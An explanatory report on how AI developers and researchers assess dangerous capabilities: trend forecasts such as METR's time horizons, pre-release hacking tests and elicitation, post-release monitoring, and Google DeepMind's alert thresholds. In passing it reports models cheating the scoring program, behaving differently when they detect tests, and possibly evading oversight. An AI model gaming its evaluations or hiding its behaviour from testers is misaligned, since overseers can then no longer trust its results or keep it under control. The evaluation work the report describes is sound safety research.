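# Staged evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities: forecasts, pre-release tests and monitoring in use

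## What can be observed at each stage

Dangerous-capability assessment means finding out whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers do this in three stages: they forecast a model's abilities before it exists, test the finished or nearly finished model before release, and monitor what people ask of it and what it does once it is in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that risk assessments help determine whether companies can deploy systems costing billions of dollars. It also states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

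### From forecast to live use

Take a developer that is planning a new model and worries that it might help an attacker break into company networks.

Before training, the developer can examine only earlier models, small experimental models, and the record of how fast scores on hacking exercises rose from one generation to the next. It can also ask experts how they expect those scores to change. Almost everything specific to the new model is still unknown, including any jump in capability that a better training method might bring. The main advantage of a forecast is that it can be made a year or more before the model is ready, but nobody can check it until the model exists.

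Once a model exists, testers can give it tools in the laboratory and run it on the same task hundreds of times. For hacking they typically use "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, comparing a model with earlier ones on automated tests takes days. Checking for one particular skill that experts regard as the obstacle to an attack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help, takes so many resources that developers may not be able to do it for every model. Laboratory tests also don't include real attackers, who have their own tools and may use a second model to make up for the first one's weaknesses. *International AI Safety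 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in the laboratory may differ from their behaviour outside it.

After release, the developer can monitor real users' requests, within minutes if its filters are automatic. But harm may already be under way by then, and much remains hidden. A request to scan a network for weaknesses looks the same whether it comes from the network's owner or a thief, and the developer rarely learns what happened after the model answered. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people can run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

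Monitoring data are also easy to misread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares them with the counts that self-driving car companies keep of crashes and of times the automation disengages. Those counts can be accurate and still not show which car is safer. Likewise, if flagged hacking requests double in a month, the model may have become more useful to attackers, or it may have twice as many users.

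### Capability, propensity and uplift

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from the field, while risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard. How large a risk it poses depends on who can access it, what they want, and how well the targeted networks are defended.

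A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, points out that either can be worrying without the other. An obedient model may help a criminal, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do damage. Most of the tests in this report concern capability.

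Musheno pictures an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The rungs are the skills, money and access the attacker already has, and a model adds more. Working attack code may still leave a beginner with most of the climb ahead, but it may be all that was missing for a criminal gang with its own servers and a way of collecting ransoms.

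*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the extra advantage a determined user gets from the model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software he already has. To measure it, researchers compare the performance of a group that has the model with that of a similar group that has the same resources except the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

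A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers often define these thresholds in terms of uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a hacking threshold that a model would cross by giving "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, enough to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The paper rightly criticizes the framework for never specifying how much uplift counts as material. Without a number, two people can read the same trial and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

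Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools or further training. This effort determines how useful most test results are.

### The scheme of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of how the stages fit together. It had 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and called for tests to feed directly into decisions. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) divided the process into four phases.

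Before training, the developer tests weaker models and tries to predict how the planned one will perform. If the results or predictions are worrying, it can delay training, change the data or the training method, or build a smaller model. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals and stops if they reveal a serious enough problem. Before release, its own staff and outside researchers and auditors test the model, and their results go into a written assessment of whether to release it and with which restrictions. After release, the developer widens access gradually, monitors inputs and outputs, and designs new tests based on anything unexpected. It may also test the model again after an update, such as a connection to new tools. It then uses what it has learned from the model in use to help decide on the next training run.

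Alongside these steps, the developer sends reports to regulators, other developers and the scientific community, and keeps security strict enough for the model. Shevlane and colleagues also noted that a model could need testing before the developer's own engineers use it, since a coding assistant with the wrong skills could insert subtle flaws into the company's software.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself behaves badly. A developer can then act on capability results before settling the harder question of how the model is inclined to behave. The paper warns about what could go wrong, including too much trust in a clean result. It sets no numerical thresholds, and on time for testing it suggests only that standards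 or regulation could require a minimum.

### Three questions about any result

**Does the test measure the ability it names?** Researchers call this construct validity. Glazunov and Brand (2024), engineers at Google's Project Zero, which hunts for software vulnerabilities, ran several models on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. One group of tasks asked the model to make a program crash through an advanced memory error. Reading through the results, they noticed that many of the programs contained a much easier way to cause a crash, which the test's designers had not intended. When they removed it and ran the tests again, the best score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The final score alone would not have revealed the shortcut. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators should also read the record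 of what a model did on the way to its answer.

Test results can overstate or understate the danger outside the laboratory, which is a problem of external validity. Glazunov and Brand observe that each of their puzzles is certain to contain a bug, and that the way to reach it is always the same. Much of real security research consists of working out where to look in a large system, so a high score on puzzles can overstate the danger. Trials with human participants can overstate it too, because the organisers give participants a clear goal and a working set-up that a real attacker would have to arrange himself. Tests can also understate the danger, because a real attacker may have more time or better tools than the testers had.

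The evidence is thinnest on whether a result predicts later events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits comparison with a proven standard, on the ground that none exists for the properties it studies. The Frontier Model Forum likewise accepts that nobody can yet reliably say what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability. The obvious remedy is to record predictions and compare them with what monitoring later finds. But if a warning leads the developer to block the dangerous use, the predicted attacks won't occur, and monitoring can't show whether the warning was correct.

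### Why a failed task proves so little

A model that breaks into a test network by the intended route has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it poorly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

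The standard example uses GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date, but the lesson still holds. One group of tasks in CyberSecEval 2 concerned buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data to a region of memory than it can hold, overwriting the memory next to it. Meta's researchers showed the model the program and asked for an answer without letting it reason first. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

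Glazunov and Brand gave the same model tools to browse the code, debug it, run small scripts, and automatically check its answers. It averaged 0.71 with one attempt per task and 1.00 with ten. These figures are average scores that include partial credit, though people often retell them as 5%, 71% and 100% of tasks solved. Extra attempts alone do not explain the change, since under Meta's original prompt the model scored only 0.20 with 20 attempts, all of it from partial solutions. Adding one sentence telling Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised that model's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

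When a model fails to show a dangerous ability in a test, the failure is stronger evidence that the ability is absent if the test was likely to reveal it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that testers start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. If their methods would reveal the ability in only one in five cases where it is present, a failure should lower their estimate to about 26%. If their methods would reveal it nine times in ten, the same failure should lower the estimate to about 4%. Barnett and Thiergart argue, however, that no principled method exists for telling which of these situations the testers are in.

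To assess the risk of human misuse, testers do not need to find everything a model can do, only more than attackers could. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers seek this advantage by testing versions of the model that seldom refuse, sometimes with extra training in the skill of concern. They may treat a result as valid only for a limited time, because outsiders keep inventing better techniques. The advantage disappears if attackers obtain the weights. It also does not help against a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden ability exists.

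### When a warning comes in time

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Lead time is the interval between the warning and the moment when somebody can use the capability to do harm, and the condition is:

lead time > time to decide + time to put safeguards in place

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer of the network-hacking model needs 13 weeks to respond, with three to decide what to do and ten to build filters and a vetting system for customers with a legitimate need. A forecast 30 weeks before the planned release leaves 17 weeks to spare. A laboratory test four weeks before release leaves the developer nine weeks short. If the warning comes from monitoring and an attacker is already at work, the lead time is zero and the networks stay exposed until the safeguards are ready.

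The developer can make up the missing nine weeks by postponing the release if harm only becomes possible at release. But thieves could steal the weights earlier, or the model could do damage during internal use. Developers also try to gain time by watching for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear first, and by setting alert thresholds below the level they consider dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is dependable, because the weaker ability and the dangerous one might appear together.

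Postponement costs money, and the warning may be wrong. Suppose the nine-week delay costs the developer $180 million, and the attacks that the safeguards would prevent would cost $6 billion. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of the attacks is above 3%, or above 6% if the safeguards would prevent only half the damage. This policy is correct even though, at a 3% chance, 97 out of 100 delays turn out to have been unnecessary.

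For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to err towards testing too many models, since missing a capability does more harm than running an extra test. Holding back a finished model is a bigger step and also harms other people, because defenders use hacking skills too. Musheno cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. If the nine-week delay also cost defenders 300 million dollars' worth of protection, the break-even chance in the first calculation would rise from 3% to 8%.

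## Forecasting from trends: METR's time horizon

The best-known forecasts of AI capability extend a trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters who expect the trend to continue can use it to estimate the capabilities of models that developers have not yet trained.

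### How METR builds the measure

METR starts from more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of each task. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who checked the task for faults.

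METR then gives the model tools through software called a scaffold. In the elicitation step, it tries out this set-up on a small group of tasks and adjusts it. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger group. A measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs, about 1,000 in total, could in theory finish in a day, but things break, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring program.

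The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the results. It predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H50)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, H50 is the 50% horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H50, the formula gives one half. For the 80% horizon, set P(t) to 0.8. Then (t / H50)^k must equal 1/4, so:

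H80 = H50 / 4^(1/k)

If success fell off sharply as tasks got longer, with k at 3, the 80% horizon would be 63% of the 50% horizon. Real curves are much flatter. In the original paper, the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones, and the gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would finish 71% of one-hour tasks and 28% of tasks that take a human 24 hours.

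The curve is flat because task length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It also consistently fails some shorter tasks, so requiring 80% success makes the horizon much shorter. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

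The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, but people often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would need less time.

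### Extending the line

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the 50% horizons that made the chart famous. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at 12 hours. On a logarithmic scale, points like these lie close to a straight line, and the forecast extends it:

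H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon today, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. Choosing d is difficult. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update and credits the figure to the news site The Information. The table starts each forecast at 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable with the January tasks.

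| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 275 hours | 6.9 |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 4.0 |
| 131 days | 110 hours | 2.8 |
| 196 days | 58 hours | 1.5 |

To estimate lead time, it is more useful to choose a time horizon and calculate when models will reach it. Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger safeguards once models can do a month of skilled work, or 160 hours. Starting from 16 hours, that is 3.3 doublings, so the developer would have 296 days at the fastest rate and 651 days at the slowest, a difference of nearly a year.

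A longer history offers more data, but much of it comes from models that worked very differently from today's. Recent models are more relevant, but there are few of them, and part of their rapid progress may come from a large shift of computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which a developer can't repeat indefinitely. METR compared several curves for models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. This is decent evidence that growth was exponential over those six years, but much weaker evidence about whether the doubling time over the next year will be three months or six.

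### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to locate the 50% point. By early 2026, it had few tasks left that models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took humans eight hours or less. Even the enlarged set had only 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

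The model's headline figure of 12 hours therefore had a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66, as Lee points out. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, an increase that takes about eleven months at a doubling time of 89 days, so METR's data could not distinguish this model from one most of a year behind or ahead on the same chart. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. That was a fair reading of one data point, but later models have made it harder to defend.

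In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR warns that it has limited staff and doesn't measure every notable model. In the summer of 2026 the chart still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. A model that fools the scoring program gets full marks for a task it hasn't done, and METR has to decide how to count the run. In June 2026, METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating.

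This choice can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. With k at 0.6, the 50% horizon is then about 8, 16 or 31 hours. Counting cheating as failure seems right for an employer who wants the work done. It is less obviously right for somebody worried about hacking, because a model that breaks the scoring program has demonstrated a relevant skill.

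### The update of November 2026

METR responded with new measurements, published on 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper covers publicly released models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than any in the old set, and some are more open-ended.

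The exponential trend continued on work that a program can check. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. This is a second-hand press figure, and it is too round for fine comparisons with the earlier series. If it is about right, these models can finish tasks more than twice as long as the 16 hours that earlier tests could measure.

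The results were much weaker on work that needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said the result didn't surprise him.

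A plausible reason for the split is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can tell at once whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue, where nobody may know the answer for a year. If this is the whole explanation, the time horizon is a good guide to abilities with quick, clear feedback but a poor guide to others. Two tasks provide little evidence for deciding this, and a low score on an open-ended task depends on the markers' taste.

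*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far errors in the human times could distort the trend. This pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data appeared nine days after the update. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it rests on a couple of attempts or a guess, and excludes people who tried and failed. Allowing for the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

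None of these variations moved the doubling time by 10% or more. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on the chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times shifts the forecast date for any given level by a little over four months, however far away that date is, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could affect the slope, which only METR has the data to check. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the chart understates recent growth.

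### Trend forecasts for hacking

General software skill isn't itself a dangerous capability. UK AISI has applied the same idea to hacking, measuring how the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows over time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models it tested exceeded both trends.

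The first revision, from 8 months per doubling to 4.7, leaves developers less time to prepare. A developer that expects serious danger at eight times the present horizon is three doublings away from it, so its lead time falls from two years to 14 months. Even that estimate may be too long, because some models have beaten the faster trend as well. Models also change after the first test. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* notes that Claude Mythos Preview had already improved substantially on the version that UK AISI first examined.

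*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, early 2025) offers a cleaner test because it gives specific numbers and dates. It forecasts in two steps. The first step predicts a model's general ability from its release date, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. These ratings had risen along a nearly straight line. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to predict scores on particular benchmarks from the rating.

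To choose this method, the researchers forecast the scores of 38 existing models on six benchmarks, using only data that would have been available at earlier dates, and compared the forecasts with the actual scores. The method's typical error for the leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. The error was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates, and almost 20 when they predicted ratings from training compute and then scores from ratings.

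Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for most benchmarks, one for models in a simple set-up and one for models in the best public set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the researchers' simple set-up and 62% in the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% and 87% respectively. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is between the two forecasts and closer to the higher one.

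For Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a web summary of the same work, forecasts scores of 55% and 66% for January 2026. It forecasts that the best set-ups will reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score close to 100%. Anthropic allowed a generous 30 attempts per exercise, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a score that high before the interval began suggests that progress was faster than forecast on the benchmark most directly relevant to harm.

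The paper contains two likely reasons. Almost all of its data came from models that predated heavy use of reinforcement learning and long reasoning when answering, and some of the authors said at the outset that this probably made the estimates too conservative. Apollo Research also observes that few people had yet tried hard to score well on Cybench, so the supposed upper forecast rested on weak elicitation. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the interval for expert-level performance ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that hardly any outcome could have contradicted it.

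### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He uses data from Google and OpenAI, which have begun to publish how often their agents succeed on tasks their own researchers assign. By his calculation, Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

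Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizon inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The inferred horizon is 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

METR largely agrees with him about the level of the horizons. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Its follow-up work found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The original paper had already found weaker performance on "messier" tasks, and the judgement tasks of November 2026 point the same way. Part of the gap also comes from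 the speed of the humans used for comparison. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, which would account for a good share of a 33-fold difference.

His claim about growth is harder to accept as it stands. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November report he relies on, estimates that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to the geometric midpoints of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. On this estimate the horizon doubled about every five months, which is still fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months.

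The 80% point on the same two curves moves only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These figures are rough, because the point lies far outside the bands and a fit to two points is poor. Still, they suggest how both sides can be right about the same data. The agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing a share of short ones, which flattened the curve. Naam focuses on the short-task end, which barely moved.

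The success rate that matters depends on the harm. A company that wants to hand over its research to AI needs reliability, so Naam's figures are the better guide there. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An attacker who can try a thousand networks may be content with one success in ten, in which case the 50% horizon is stricter than necessary.

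Hacking also resembles METR's tasks more closely than most office work does, because it is usually clear whether the attacker has got in. But Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, including that they involve no other agents and that few of them punish mistakes. An intruder in a defended network faces opponents, and one mistake can alert them. Witkin goes too far, though, in saying that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. One of Witkin's reasons is that so few people supplied the human completion times, but the doubling time changed little when ErnestScribbler varied those times.

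METR also estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, which is evidence against reading the trend as slow. Naam cites this estimate too, along with economists who attribute much of the speed-up to higher spending.

### Who uses the forecasts

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry analysts follow METR's time-horizon chart, and that developers compete for the highest score. It links the chart to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centres and chips in the hope that the trend continues.

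Forecasters use the horizon to help predict when AI could automate its own development. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published new dates in November 2026 after METR's report on Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the move to earlier dates but complained that much of it was overdue, because the developers had been describing the same pace for months. He also warned against plans that depend on the crucial events happening, or not happening, in 2027.

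Governments get similar advice from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. The report recommends treating forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war, preparing for it even if its probability is disputed. It also recommends deciding in advance which observations would force a rethink, and lists time horizons among the indicators to follow. One of its examples is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

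Such a trigger needs a stated reliability. Suppose it is set at tasks that take two working weeks, or 80 hours, and the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 80 hours at 50% reliability in the spring of 2027. If the 80% horizon is still one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, they would reach 80 hours at 80% reliability about eight months later, near the end of 2027. If an agency had written only "can complete" in its plan, it would have to decide which date it meant after the first had passed.

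## Early-warning tests: Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A developer can test each new model for signs that it is getting close to a dangerous ability, instead of extrapolating a trend. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built its safety policy around such tests and uses alert thresholds as warnings.

### How the alarm works

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. This was still the newest version the company listed at the end of July.

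Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the hacking level when its help with high-impact attacks adds severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Other levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

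"Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to each critical level. The testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that outsiders are likely to give it. The alert threshold is slightly below the critical level, and a model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full round of tests. The threshold can be based on expert judgement as well as scores, so it isn't always a number that an outsider could check.

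When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of better protection against theft of the weights and tighter control over what users can get from the model, for example through refusal training, monitoring and identity checks. If the model has reached the critical level, the company also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept that argument before the company releases the model to outside users.

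Google DeepMind runs the full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first runs a less intensive check using general benchmarks, and repeats the full assessment only if the gain in ability could undermine its earlier conclusion. It may also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small group of trusted testers.

The rules for AI research differ slightly. With hacking or weapons, an outsider may work harder than the company did to draw out a model's abilities, so the tests need a margin for that. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try harder than its own engineers to speed up AI research, so it may also use records of its own progress to judge how close the dangerous capability is.

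### Fewer numbers in each version

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was more specific about timing. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms into one measure of progress. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

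The company would design the tests so that it was confident a model would reach an alert threshold before coming within sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. It called this margin a safety buffer. If a model reached the threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching the critical level without safeguards. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 used the same design. Barnett and Thiergart note that both policies discussed the buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on one implicitly.

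Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" and replaced the sixfold interval with a promise to test regularly. If progress became too fast for the buffer, the company could test more often or move the threshold. Under the new version, a response plan "may involve" a hold on development.

Version 3.1 doesn't mention a hold in its account of response plans, though it still sets conditions for further development and for release. It allows a plan to move the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable because an alert that every new model sets off is useless. But the company alone decides whether a model is still far from the critical level, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis,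 considers the update an improvement overall but criticizes its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

Some of the critical levels also no longer include numbers. In 2024, the first level for AI research gave a threefold faster pace of algorithmic progress as an example. In 2025 the example was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and in 2026 the level requires only progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The 2025 hacking level required a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack, and the 2026 level has no figure. The new wording is closer to the harm the company cares about, but it makes it harder to say how far below the level an alert threshold is.

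Version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns weapons, and another concerns models that understand their situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that the company can't rule out them undermining human control.

Other developers' commitments also vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine include commitments on when or how often to test, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR counted Google DeepMind in both groups, based on version 3.0 of its policy.

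### The hacking alert

Google DeepMind's model documents for 2025 and 2026 show its alert thresholds in use and how late the public can learn of the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April, about three weeks after people outside the company began using the model, and said that a report on dangerous-capability tests was "coming soon".

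Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind had focused its analysis of hacking on how much cheaper a high-impact attack would become if the attacker built the model into a larger AI system. Measuring cost is sensible because a model can make attacks more common even if skilled teams could already carry out all of them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) introduced the company's next model in February 2026. Google ran additional hacking tests on it because of the earlier alert, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The summary reports that the model also reached the hacking alert threshold but not the critical level, and that Google kept safeguards active for both hacking and weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) says in a blog post that its general policy is to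 begin applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

So the alert led to more testing while the company still judged the model to be below the dangerous level, which is how the framework is meant to work. It is harder to tell whether the warning came early enough. Nobody can measure the lead time until a later model reaches the critical level, and a second alert adds little unless the company also says how much closer the new model is. A model 5% of the way from the alert threshold to the critical level and one 80% of the way there would both be reported as "alert reached, critical level not reached", although the difference matters a great deal to anyone preparing defences.

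The public can learn of an alert from these documents, but the framework doesn't commit Google DeepMind to telling governments first. In 2024 the company was considering whether to notify outside bodies when a model met a test threshold. Under version 3.1, it aims to inform governments only once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

ConductAtlas also notes that Google considers a model acceptably safe if it stays below the alert threshold. This inference is reliable only to the extent that testers have elicited the model's full capabilities.

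### How long a buffer lasts

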